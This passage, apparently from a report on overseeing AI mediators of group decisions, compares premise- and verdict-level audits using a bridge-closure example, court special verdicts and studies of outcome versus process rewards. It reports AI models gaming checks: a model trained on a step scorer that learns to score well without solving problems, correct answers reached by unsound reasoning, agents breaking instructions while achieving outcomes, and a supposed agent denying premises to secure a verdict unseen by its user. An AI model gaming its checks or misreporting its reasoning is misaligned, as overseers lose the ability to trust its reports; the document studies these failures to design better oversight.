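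If the race was actually a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or by 0.8, so the score stays at 1 on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, and lower if the reported winner lost. If the winner really has 60%, the auditors need about 150 ballots on average, whether ten thousand people voted or a million. If the winner has 52%, they need about 3,800.

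The audit confirms the winner but not the exact tally. If the true result was 57% to 43%, the reported 60% is wrong, but the sample will probably still reach a score of 20. The audit is therefore a verdict-level check, and officials who need the exact count have to count the ballots.

To apply this to the 10,000 comments, the overseer would draw comments at random and decide what each resident wants without seeing how the mediator classified the comment. The mediator must publish its count before the draw, and the overseer needs the original comments, stored where the mediator cannot alter them. Comments are harder to audit than ballots because some will be ambiguous.

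If the mediator uses the premise-based procedure, the overseer has to audit the majorities on the premises instead. Under the town's rule, "close the bridge" requires a majority for both P and Q. If that verdict misrepresents the group's votes, at least one of the reported majorities must be wrong, and an audit of that majority has at most a 5% chance of passing it. Auditing both majorities at 5% therefore gives a wrong verdict at most a 5% chance of going undetected. To confirm "keep it open", the overseer only needs to confirm a majority against one of the premises. In every case, the audits confirm only what residents think about the bridge, not its condition.

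### Comparing past verdicts with outcomes

The other methods rely on somebody's judgment or votes. An overseer can avoid this by recording the mediator's verdicts and seeing how the decisions turn out, but the results take a long time. Suppose a town follows a recommendation to keep open a bridge it should close, and the unsafe deck has a 2% chance of failing each year. After ten years, there is still an 82% chance that the deck has held and the decision looks like a success.

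Many results are never known. If the town closes the bridge, nobody learns whether the deck would have held. A county that closes every bridge its mediator calls unsafe will have results only for the bridges it left open. Its records might eventually show that the mediator had missed a danger, but not that it had called a sound bridge unsafe, so they would make an overcautious mediator look better than it is.

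The overseer also needs many cases. If a mediator was right about 32 of 40 bridges, its measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 250 cases. In the 100 towns, always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time, so a mediator's score means little unless it is higher than that.

A town can get some results sooner. Closing the bridge for a weekend would show how much traffic the detour can take, though not whether the deck is safe. The overseer could also give the mediator the evidence from past decisions whose results are known. These should be recent, because a model may have read about older cases in its training data and could recall the result instead of working it out.

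### Judging proposals without results

When there are no results to wait for, an overseer may ask an AI judge which of two options is better. In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested this with proposals for AI safety research, whose value is hard to know in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

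Even the experts often disagreed. Before the discussions, their estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was 53%. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only revised scores in which a researcher had strong confidence. It rose to 77% when they also kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs for the test.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even that result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals addressed the same question, models paid too much attention to how well each one answered it.

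Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right. But an overseer cannot tell when, and so has little reason to rely on an AI judge for this kind of choice.

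## Combining the two checks and acting when they disagree

An overseer who runs both checks will get one of four results, each with its own likely explanation and next step:

| Premises | Verdict | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The recommendation is sound, or both checks missed an error | Accept it, and record which premises the check covered |
| Pass | Fail | A misapplied rule, a faulty inference or a missing premise | Apply the rule again to the listed premises, then look for what the list lacks |
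| Fail | Pass | A correct verdict that rests on a wrong premise | Correct the premise, then apply the standard chosen for this type of decision |
| Fail | Fail | A wrong premise that led to a wrong verdict | Correct the premise, apply the rule again and check the new verdict |

Any failure may be a false alarm, so the overseer should confirm it against the evidence before acting on it.

A failed verdict with sound premises is the hardest result to explain. If every listed claim is true and the verdict is still wrong, the fault is in the reasoning or in something missing from the list. A premise-level check alone cannot reveal it. There are several places to look:

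- The mediator may have misapplied the connection rule. The overseer can apply the rule to the reported findings and see whether it gives the same verdict.
- The mediator may have drawn a faulty inference. A report could correctly state that 765 vehicles an hour would move to Mill Lane and that the road has room for 400 more, yet conclude that the detour is adequate.
- The list may lack a premise. Reviewers who know that the river has flooded since the last inspection have a reason to doubt the deck that may appear nowhere in the report.
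- The reviewers who judged the verdict may have used a different rule. Some might want to keep the bridge open for ambulances, which the town's rule does not mention. In that case the council has to settle the rule, since an overseer has no authority to change it.

The quickest way to tell these apart is often to ask the reviewers which fact decided the matter for them.

### An audit of 1,000 recommendations

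Suppose the mediator from the earlier calculation, with an accuracy of 0.8 and a base rate of 0.5, makes 1,000 recommendations under an "and" rule. On average, 640 have correct premises and a correct verdict, 180 have a correct verdict but at least one wrong premise, and 180 have a wrong verdict. In each of the last two groups, 160 recommendations have one wrong premise and 20 have two.

Suppose the verdict-level check catches 70% of wrong verdicts and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones. It flags 126 of the 180 wrong verdicts, 32 of the sound recommendations, and 9 of the 180 lucky ones. It flags those 9 by chance, since a lucky verdict is correct and the check is no more likely to flag it than a sound one.

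The premise-level check has the same error rates, but for each premise. It passes a recommendation with one wrong premise only if it misses that premise and raises no false alarm on the other, which has a chance of 0.3 × 0.95, or 28.5%. It passes one with two wrong premises only if it misses both, a chance of 0.3², or 9%. In each faulty group it therefore flags

160 × 0.715 + 20 × 0.91 = 132.6,

or about 133 of the 180. It also flags 62 of the sound recommendations, because each has two premises that could raise a false alarm.

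If the two checks err independently, a wrong verdict escapes only when both miss it. The premise check misses about 47, and the verdict check misses 30% of those, or about 14. Together they find about 166 of the 180. A sound recommendation has to survive three chances of a false alarm, so it passes with a chance of 0.95³, or 86%, and the checks flag about 91 of the 640. Sorting all 1,000 recommendations by result gives:

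| Result | Sound | Correct verdict, wrong premise | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 549 | 45 | 14 | 608 |
| Premises pass, verdict fails | 29 | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| Premises fail, verdict passes | 59 | 126 | 40 | 225 |
| Both fail | 3 | 7 | 93 | 103 |
| Total | 640 | 180 | 180 | 1,000 |

An overseer with time to investigate only 100 recommendations should start with those that fail both checks, since 90% of them have a wrong verdict. When a recommendation fails only the premise check, the AI has usually reached the right verdict by luck, from wrong premises. But 40 of these 225 recommendations have a wrong verdict that the verdict check missed, so the overseer should not assume that a verdict is right because it passed.

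The mediator in this calculation never misapplies the rule, so the 33 wrong verdicts with passing premises all come from errors that the premise check missed. Suppose a less careful mediator produced 50 more recommendations with correct premises and a misapplied rule. About 32 of them would pass the premise check and fail the verdict check. This combination of results would then come from a misapplied rule, a missed premise error or a false alarm about equally often. Applying the rule again in code would identify the misapplications.

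The verdict check finds 126 wrong verdicts. Adding the premise check finds 40 more, but it also adds 225 recommendations to investigate. Adding a second verdict check instead, with the same error rates as the first and independent mistakes, would find 38 more wrong verdicts and add only 77 recommendations. If nobody will use the premises, the second verdict check is the better choice, provided the overseer can find one that does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

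### When both checks share a blind spot

Both checks may depend on the same faulty inspection report, or on two AI models that misread it in the same way. Suppose neither check can detect 36 of the 180 wrong verdicts, and their mistakes on the rest are independent. Each check could still find as many wrong verdicts as before, 126 for one and 133 for the other. Together, though, they would find about 143 instead of 166. The recommendations that pass both would include 37 wrong verdicts instead of 14, or 6% instead of 2%. In the worst case, the verdict check would miss everything that the premise check missed, so the two together would find no more than the premise check alone.

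The overlap between the checks can give an estimate of how many errors remain. If the overseer confirms every flagged wrong verdict, the estimated total is

(found by the verdict check × found by the premise check) / found by both.

If the checks are independent, both catch the same 93 or so wrong verdicts, so the estimate is 126 × 133 / 93, or 180, which is correct. If they share the blind spot, both catch the same 116, and the estimate falls to 144. The formula misses the 36 errors that neither check can detect, and greater overlap between the checks makes the audit look more complete than it is.

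A better test is to plant errors. The overseer could run both checks on 50 altered recommendations with verdicts known to be wrong and count how many pass both. At the error rates above, about four would pass if the checks were independent. Ten or more would suggest that the checks share a weakness, at least for the kind of error planted. Using different evidence for each check helps prevent a shared weakness. For the bridge, an engineer could inspect the deck for the premise check while a separate panel decides the case from traffic and maintenance records.

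### Which premises to check first

Few overseers can inspect every premise, so they should start with the pivotal ones, those whose correction alone would change the verdict. An overseer can identify candidates before inspecting anything by reversing each reported finding in turn and reapplying the rule to see whether the verdict changes.

If the mediator recommends closing the bridge, it has accepted both premises, and reversing either one would keep the bridge open. Both are therefore worth inspecting, though the overseer can stop if the first turns out to be wrong. If the mediator accepted one premise and rejected the other, the overseer should start with the rejected one, because confirming that rejection is enough to confirm the verdict. The overseer needs to inspect the other premise only if the rejection was wrong. If the mediator rejected both, reversing just one wouldn't change the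 verdict, and confirming either rejection is enough to confirm it.

For the same 1,000 recommendations, and with inspections that are never wrong, the work would be:

| Premises as reported | Recommendations | Wrong verdicts | Inspections needed | Wrong verdicts per 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true ("close") | 250 | 90 | 450 | 20 |
| One true, one false ("keep open") | 500 | 80 | 600 | 13 |
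| Both false ("keep open") | 250 | 10 | 300 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 1,350 | 13 |

Determining whether every verdict is right takes 1,350 inspections, compared with 2,000 to check every premise. An overseer who can make only 450 should use them on the recommendations to close a bridge, which include half of the wrong verdicts. The best order of inspection depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of mistake is. A town that fears a collapse more than an unnecessary detour may want to start with the bridges that the mediator would keep open.

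Testing premises one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the deck is unsafe and, unlike in the original bridge case, the detour can carry the traffic, so the town should close the bridge. The mediator reports that the deck is safe and the detour inadequate. Both findings are false, but neither premise is pivotal, because either false finding is enough to keep the bridge open. The verdict changes only when the overseer corrects both. An overseer who checked only pivotal premises would miss both errors and leave an unsafe bridge open.

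Correcting one of two errors can make a correct verdict wrong. In the original case, a mediator that wrongly reports both a safe deck and an adequate detour still correctly recommends keeping the bridge open. If the overseer corrects only the deck report, the town's rule leads to closure, which is wrong. After each correction, the overseer should therefore work out again which premises are pivotal and check those before issuing a new verdict.

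In the detailed bridge report from earlier, for example, the verdict depends on the detour because the claim about lorry weights was refuted. Mill Lane has room for only 400 of the bridge's 900 vehicles an hour, so the detour would be adequate only if fewer than about 44% of drivers took it. During an earlier closure, 85% did. A rough traffic count would therefore be enough to confirm the verdict, and a precise one would waste money.

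The 1,350 inspections would leave 650 premises unchecked, and about 130 of them would be wrong. None affects a current verdict, so after settling the verdicts, the overseer needs to check only the premises that later decisions will reuse.

A mediator may reuse rules as well as findings, and one check of a rule can cover many recommendations. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system that uses human-readable rules to allocate kidneys from deceased donors. Clinicians could audit 113 rules instead of 21,574 individual organs. For each rule, they would decide whether to keep it for now, return its cases to human decision-makers, or consider the opposite action because of new policy or research. In a trial run, a language model did the auditing and recommended further review for 2,710 of 20,181 kidneys. Similarly, if a mediator uses one formula to estimate the capacity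 of forty detours, the overseer should check the formula before any single estimate.

### How courts handle conflicting answers

American civil courts have a procedure for comparing premises with a verdict. Under *Rule 49* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge can ask a jury for a special verdict, which is a written finding on each issue of fact, and then apply the law to those findings. The judge can instead ask for a general verdict, which states who wins, along with written answers to questions about the facts. Iuliano's *Jury Voting Paradoxes* compares the special verdict to the premise-based procedure and the ordinary general verdict to the conclusion-based one. A general verdict with written questions lets the judge see both the jury's premises and its conclusion.

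When the jury returns both, the judge's options depend on where the conflict is:

| What the jury returns | What the judge can do | What an overseer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and verdict agree | Enter judgment on them | Accept the recommendation |
| Answers agree with one another but not with the verdict | Enter judgment on the answers, tell the jury to reconsider, or order a new trial | Apply the rule to the premises, ask for reconsideration, or start again |
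| Answers conflict with one another and with the verdict | Tell the jury to reconsider, or order a new trial | Take no action on the recommendation until the premises are consistent |

In the middle case, the judge cannot simply keep the verdict and ignore the answers. The rule to that extent favours premises.

Iuliano thinks judges should never enter judgment on the answers either. Jurors may reasonably consider each premise more likely than not and still doubt that all of them hold, as with the mediator that gave each of two claims a 60% probability. He wants the judge to explain the conflict to the jurors and let them change their responses or resubmit them. This is good advice for a mediator that reports a group's opinions. But a judge has only the jury's word for the premises, so an overseer who has confirmed them against evidence is in a stronger position and can usually apply the rule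 directly.

Iuliano also considers making the questions conditional, so that any juror who answers "no" to one must answer "no" to every later one. In his example, six jurors consider the five elements of a contract claim. One juror accepts all five, and each of the others rejects a different one. Each element wins by five votes to one, so the claim succeeds. With conditional questions, the "yes" votes fall from five on the first element to one on the last, and the claim fails, as it would in a vote on the outcome. This removes the conflict, but the votes no longer show what most jurors thought about the later elements. An overseer who wants to check or reuse the premises should keep the questions separate.

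One part of Rule 49 would be dangerous to copy. If no party demands a jury finding on an issue and the judge makes none, the court treats the issue as decided in the way that supports the judgment. A mediator that followed this rule would assume that every missing premise is true.

Two recent appeals show how judges resolve conflicts in special verdicts. In *Lister v. City of Las Vegas* (2025), a firefighter sued because her captain, while feeding a dog, called her as if she were a dog too. The jurors found the incident offensive but not motivated by race or gender. They found no discrimination and no retaliation, yet awarded her $150,000. The trial judge asked each juror to confirm those two findings. All of them did, and the judge set the award aside. The appeal court upheld this, but noted that the judge could also have sent the jurors back to reconsider.

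An overseer would also do well to confirm the premises before changing the verdict. But the trial judge did not ask about the money, so nobody learned why the jurors had awarded it. When the premises and the verdict conflict, an overseer should ask about both.

*Brown v. Burmaster* (2026) arose after a New Orleans police officer shot a puppy. The jury found that the city's policies on training, supervision and discipline had not caused the puppy's death, but also found the city liable for failures in those three areas. The trial judge reconciled the answers by reading "liable" to mean only that the training was deficient. The appeal court rejected that reading because the judge's own instructions had made causation a condition of liability. Judge Willett wrote that a jury "cannot reject the premise yet impose the consequence", and the court ordered a new trial on the city's liability alone.

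Courts must try to reconcile conflicting answers before ordering a new trial, and an overseer can do the same when a harmless reading is available. But an overseer who gives a mediator's words a meaning they did not have when it wrote them only hides the conflict. *Brown* also shows why a form should ask about premises and conclusions separately. One question combined the city's failures with its liability, so nobody could tell from the answer which of the two the jurors had in mind. Even the type of form can be disputed, as in an employment case summarised in the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025), where an appeal court had to decide whether the jury had completed general or special verdict forms.

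### Checking admissibility separately

Before checking whether a recommendation is correct, an overseer can check whether it is admissible, meaning the group could act on it without breaking its own constraints. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) describes such an audit for investment advice. An ordinary program tests each recommendation against fixed rules before anyone looks at investment returns. It rejects advice that would have the client spend more cash than they have, buy something outside the permitted list or pay avoidable fees. It also rejects advice that cites a fact not in the case file.

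In one of their scenarios, a client has $900 to invest and the broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000, or part of $1,000, in an order. A single order costs $2.50, but two orders of $450 cost $5, so the program rejects the split. Because the program applies fixed tests to stored inputs, anyone can rerun the audit and get the same result.

Barbieri and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of a reference policy's choices that an adviser made too. They ran five artificial advisers through 120 scenarios, five times each:

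| Adviser | Admissible runs | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every constraint | 100% | 0.92 |
| Splits orders needlessly | 58% | 0.94 |
| Cites facts not in the file | 67% | 0.92 |
| Overspends | 50% | 0.68 |
| Changes its choices between runs | 95% | 0.32 |

The adviser that agreed most with the reference gave inadmissible advice in 42% of its runs. A verdict-level check that compared only the chosen investments would have passed it. The adviser that cited unsupported facts agreed with the reference as often as the one that followed every constraint, so the same check could not have distinguished them. Barbieri and colleagues designed these advisers to fail in particular ways, so the percentages show that advice can agree with the reference and still be inadmissible, but not how often this happens in practice.

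Real models also struggled on 24 harder scenarios, where GPT-5.5 gave admissible advice in 60% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 53%. GPT-5.5's failures were all in arithmetic, while Opus 4.8 often left out the amounts. Adding the rules to the prompt barely helped, but supplying the results of the fee calculations raised the rates to 100% and 99%. An overseer who finds this pattern should use ordinary code for the calculations instead of asking the mediator to try harder.

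The audit can confirm that a cited fact is in the file, but not that the fact is true or supports the recommendation, so it does not replace a premise-level check. The reference policy isn't a correct answer, since dividing the money equally earned a higher return in the researchers' test on past prices.

When a recommendation fails an admissibility test, a high score elsewhere should not make up for it. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice to industrial plants, reports advice as ineligible if it fails a mandatory requirement and gives it no overall score. An overseer who averaged the results instead could approve a well-argued recommendation that the group has no power to carry out.

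AI agents can also reach the right outcome in an unacceptable way. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on jobs such as rearranging a dinner by email, using simulated versions of 35 online services. Some jobs came with extra instructions, such as checking a prerequisite before acting or basing claims on retrieved evidence. An attempt at one of these jobs succeeded only if it achieved the outcome and followed the instructions. Among the failed attempts, 30.6% achieved the outcome but broke an instruction. The job writers chose instructions they expected to cause failures, so the share may be lower in ordinary use.

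For the bridge, the town could write its constraints as yes-or-no tests: whether it has the money to close the bridge, whether it has given the legally required notice, and whether roadworks block the detour. These tests cost little, so it makes sense to run them before paying an engineer to inspect the deck.

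## How mediators and participants respond to each kind of check

A check can change what it measures. If a developer trains a mediator on audit results, or a county keeps only the mediators that pass, later recommendations will shift toward whatever scores well on the audit. Participants can also change what they tell a mediator once they know which of their statements will count.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

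Developers improve many language models with reinforcement learning. The model answers a question many times, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training makes the kinds of answers that earn high rewards more likely. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, like a verdict-level check, while a process reward scores each step of the reasoning, like a premise-level check.

In the 100 towns of the earlier calculation, 82 recommendations would earn an outcome reward, and 18 of those rest on a wrong premise. Training on this reward would reinforce the false findings along with the sound ones. It might also teach the mediator to ignore the evidence. With five premises under an "and" rule, always answering "no" would earn the reward slightly more often than judging each premise with 80% accuracy.

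*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two, using school mathematics. Models trained on final answers and models trained on worked human solutions got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 16.6% and 14.8%. Their reasoning differed more. The best model trained directly on final answers made a wrong step in 12.4% of its correct answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. These figures are rough because annotators often disagreed about what counted as an error.

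A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used about 800,000 human labels on individual steps to train a step scorer. Given many solutions to each competition problem, the scorer picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On newer exam questions it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers. The study did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so its results do not show how that model would have responded to the scorer.

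### Miracle Steps

More recent work has looked closely at what outcome rewards leave uncorrected. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on final answers to mathematics problems. Four annotators then studied solutions that reached the correct answer by unsound reasoning, and sorted the flaws into six types:

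| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero, which happens to do no harm | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests three cases and asserts the rule for all numbers | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Goes through confused steps, then suddenly states the correct result | 21 |
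| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value | 15 |

To see where the Miracle Steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with a Miracle Step and 63% of the problems with other flaws. The model had probably memorised some answers in its earlier training, though the evidence is only a correlation. A mediator could similarly recall what a city decided in a well-known public case and attach reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.

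The researchers then replaced the outcome reward with a score from 0 to 10 based on a rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, stating what any sound solution must establish, and another small model learned to score solutions against it. On one hard competition, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

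The mix of flaws also changed. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, but errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer and more explicit derivations, which leave more room for small slips. An overseer might see a similar rise when a mediator starts to state more of its premises, since there would be more to flag.

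Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples and judged the final results, so an error it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at all three stages. A manual review found no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model. The small scorer was less reliable, and about 18% of the solutions it gave full marks had flawed reasoning.

### Rewarding an answer only if its reasoning holds

A stricter reward requires both a correct answer and a sound derivation. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PRIME* after human annotators examined responses to university-level science and engineering questions and found that about 17% were "lucky guesses". In their example, a model asked for the area of a circle with a radius of 2 uses the formula for the circumference and gets 4π, which is also the area.

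The stricter reward requires a separate model, called a verifier, to approve the derivation before a correct answer earns any reward. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised the average score on seven tests from 37.1% to 41.7% for one model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a larger one. However, the larger model's score on one broad science test fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

These gains came from training with GPT-OSS-120B, a verifier that misses many lucky guesses. It caught 45.9% of those in PRIME, a benchmark of 2,530 expert-labelled solutions that Wang and colleagues built to test verifiers. That was the best result of the eight verifiers tested on the lucky guesses. CompassVerifier, which was built specifically for verification, caught 4.7%. Ordinary cases are probably easier, because Wang and colleagues kept only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B had given inconsistent judgments.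 If a verifier caught 46% of the 18 lucky recommendations in the 100 towns, about 10 would still earn a reward.

Wang and colleagues compared five verifiers and found that better verifiers produced better models. A verifier's accuracy on PRIME predicted the trained model's average score almost perfectly, although five is a small sample.

Models can also learn unsound reasoning from the worked examples they are trained on. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) estimate that 7.0% of the solutions in a widely used dataset have a correct answer but flawed reasoning, because the dataset's makers checked only the answers. Their verifier checks a summary of the key steps, which saves time for models and human annotators. An overseer could also check a summary of a long deliberation, provided the summary keeps any faulty steps.

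### Mixing the two rewards

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) varied how much weight each reward got in training a very small model on school mathematics. The process reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for answers much longer than that solution. GPT-4o helped classify the errors.

| Reward | Correct answers | Logically valid reasoning |
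|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |

The model trained only on process rewards gave the most correct answers but had the smallest share of valid reasoning, which contradicts the abstract's claim that process rewards lead to sounder reasoning. It wrote long chains that repeated steps and contradicted themselves, even though many of the individual calculations were right. Adding a small outcome reward lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and nearly tripled the share of valid reasoning. Increasing the outcome weight further did not keep helping, and a mix with 90% outcome reward scored 49.3%, below outcome reward alone.

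Palandye and colleagues ran each version once and assessed validity on 45 questions, so the gap between 22% and 40% is eight questions. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that scoring premises one by one will make them fit together. A mediator could earn full marks for true statements about the deck and the detour while drawing a contradictory conclusion from them.

### Learning to find errors from outcomes alone

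Results with outcome rewards are more encouraging when the model being trained is a judge. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong overall. For each one, the judge reasoned in writing, marked every step and predicted whether the final answer was correct. Although only the prediction was rewarded, the judge's F1 score for locating the first faulty step in mathematics solutions rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

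Uesato and colleagues trained a scorer only on final answers, yet it agreed with human labels on the steps more often (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels (77%). They suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer.

In agent tasks, where a model searches for information or uses software tools, the same judge improved much less, correctly locating the first error in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7%. Fan and colleagues explain that a faulty step in mathematics usually spoils the answer, so a judge has to check the steps to predict the result. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, in which case no single step is clearly wrong. Another judge learned a shortcut in mathematics and became better at predicting which answers were wrong but worse at locating the errors in them.

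Fan and colleagues also derive a minimum for how much the judge's written reasoning must reveal about the steps. In simplified form,

information about the steps ≥ U − E − L,

where U is the uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, E is the uncertainty that comes from the judge's own mistakes, and L is whatever uncertainty about the answer remains once the correctness of every step is known.

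For yes-or-no choices, U can be very small. With five premises, the mediator in the earlier calculation reaches the correct verdict 95.8% of the time. Learning whether its verdict is correct provides about 0.25 bits of information, where one bit is the result of a fair coin toss. Learning whether each of its five findings is correct would provide 3.6 bits. Even a judge that predicted verdicts perfectly would be guaranteed to reveal only about 7% of the information about the premises, though it might learn more than the reward requires.

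### When a mediator learns to pass the check

The case against process rewards is that the step scorer is usually another language model, which can be wrong or exploited. An exact check of the final answer leaves little room for error or exploitation. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step scorers bring back the gaming that exact checks had removed, and proposes testing steps with ordinary code where possible.

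In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a small model on the combined scores of a step scorer, ignoring whether the model's answers were right. The scores climbed while correctness stayed nearly flat. The model answered 31.2% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 71.1% for the same model trained on outcomes. Its solutions had neatly numbered steps and recurring stock words, and could get a high score despite a basic error. The scorer used in training gave them an average of 0.51, but an independent scorer gave them 0.03. This damage is not inevitable, since a larger model did almost equally well with either reward.

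Their remedy is to trust the outcome check whenever some attempts succeed and others fail, and to use step scores only when every attempt fails and the outcome check can't distinguish between them. Adding this rule to the failed training method brought the small model back to 71.0%. An overseer can borrow the other part of the experiment by keeping one premise checker out of training. If a mediator's scores rise on the checker used in training but not on the one kept out, it is probably just learning to score well on the first.

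The way an overseer combines premise scores also affects which premises a mediator includes. Suppose that one of a report's five premises is false and the score is the share that pass. The report gets 80%, and adding fifteen true but trivial premises raises this to 95%. Lightman and colleagues instead multiplied the estimated chances that each step was correct, which prevents padding but means that every added premise lowers the score. If the checker is 98% sure of each, five premises score 90% and twenty score 67%, so the mediator scores higher by leaving premises out. The small legal model described earlier raised fewer issues after training, probably for a similar reason. The overseer can reduce both problems by deciding in advance which premises a report must address, though the mediator could still choose true facts that mislead.

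### From mathematics to public choices

None of these experiments trained a mediator on public decisions. The finding most likely to apply there is that outcome rewards leave wrong premises in place, and the problem may well be worse outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues note that a bad derivation in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding answers indirectly rewards good reasoning. In other fields, bad behaviour can increase the reward. For example, a system rewarded for user satisfaction might influence people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. A mediator trained on participants' approval, as the Habermas Machine was, has this kind of outcome reward.

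Exploiting a scorer should also carry over, because it depends more on the scorer's weaknesses than on the subject. The remedy may not carry over, because Agrawal and colleagues could fall back on answers known to be correct, and a town deciding about its bridge has none.

The gains from process rewards are harder to predict. A verifier can test a mathematical derivation by working through it, but reasoning alone can't establish whether lorries over 18 tonnes use the bridge. If a process reward scored premises without checking them against the traffic survey, it would mostly teach the mediator to write plausible ones. The checker needs the evidence, so assigning each reward takes far more work than in mathematics.

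### Participants who care only about the verdict

People can also game a check on premises. Suppose three council members use the premise-based procedure under the town's rule, and honestly believe the following:

| | Deck unsafe? | Detour adequate? | Close the bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Premise-based result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

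Member B wants the bridge to stay open and doesn't care what goes on the record. B falsely reports that the deck is safe, which reverses the majority on that premise and keeps the bridge open. In the original bridge case, the deck is unsafe and the detour inadequate, as B really believes. The lie therefore gives the town the correct verdict but a false finding about the deck, which only a premise-level check would expose.

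Member C could achieve the same thing by reporting that the detour is inadequate. If B and C both reject both premises to be safe, while A accepts both, the vote on each premise is two to one against, the same as the vote on closure.

A procedure is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting a judgment. In *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) show that the premise-based procedure is strategy-proof only for "reason-oriented" people, who care about the group's findings on the premises. The conclusion-based procedure is less open to manipulation, since a member who wants the bridge open has no better option than voting to keep it open.

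Dietrich and List also find that if everyone is "outcome-oriented", caring only about the verdict, the two procedures produce identical judgments in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their own report. The votes of A, B and C after the lies are an example. Bovens and Rabinowicz proved that the premise-based procedure has an advantage in being right for the right reasons, but that advantage depends on honest votes and disappears here. Using a cleverer voting rule does not generally solve the problem, because Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem similar to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the classic result on tactical voting in elections.

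A council whose members nearly always accept both premises or reject both may be choosing the verdict first. If the two premises are independent and each member judges each with an accuracy of 0.7, honest members will accept one and reject the other at least 42% of the time on average. Honest members who rely on the same source could also produce the suspicious pattern, so it is only a reason to look at the evidence. Members have much less to gain from lying about the condition of the deck if the mediator takes that condition from an inspection and uses their views only to decide what to inspect.

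AI agents that deliberate for their users could make misreporting more common. An agent told to secure a particular verdict might work out which premise to deny, and its user might never know.

### Voters who all want the correct verdict

People may vote strategically even when they all want the best decision. de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, study such groups, in which each member has imperfect evidence about the premises. They find that voting on the premises makes better use of the members' information in any finite group. But the advantage is generally marginal when many members judge independently, because a vote on the verdict almost always comes close to the ideal too.

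This seems to contradict List's result that large groups voting on the verdict can almost always reject a true "P and Q". The difference is that List's members vote sincerely, while these members take account of how the others will vote. Suppose that each has an accuracy of 0.6, and that members who accept just one premise vote "yes" 40% of the time instead of never. The expected share of "yes" votes becomes:

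| The facts | Sincere voting | Adjusted voting |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 36% | 55% |
| One true, one false | 24% | 45% |
| Both false | 16% | 35% |

With adjusted voting, a "yes" majority is likely only when both premises are true, so a large group will almost always be correct. But many members have to vote against their own evidence, at a rate that depends on everyone's accuracy. An operator could program a panel of AI agents to do this, but a town council is unlikely to manage it, and its votes would leave no usable record of what members thought about the deck.

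### Answering for the process or the outcome

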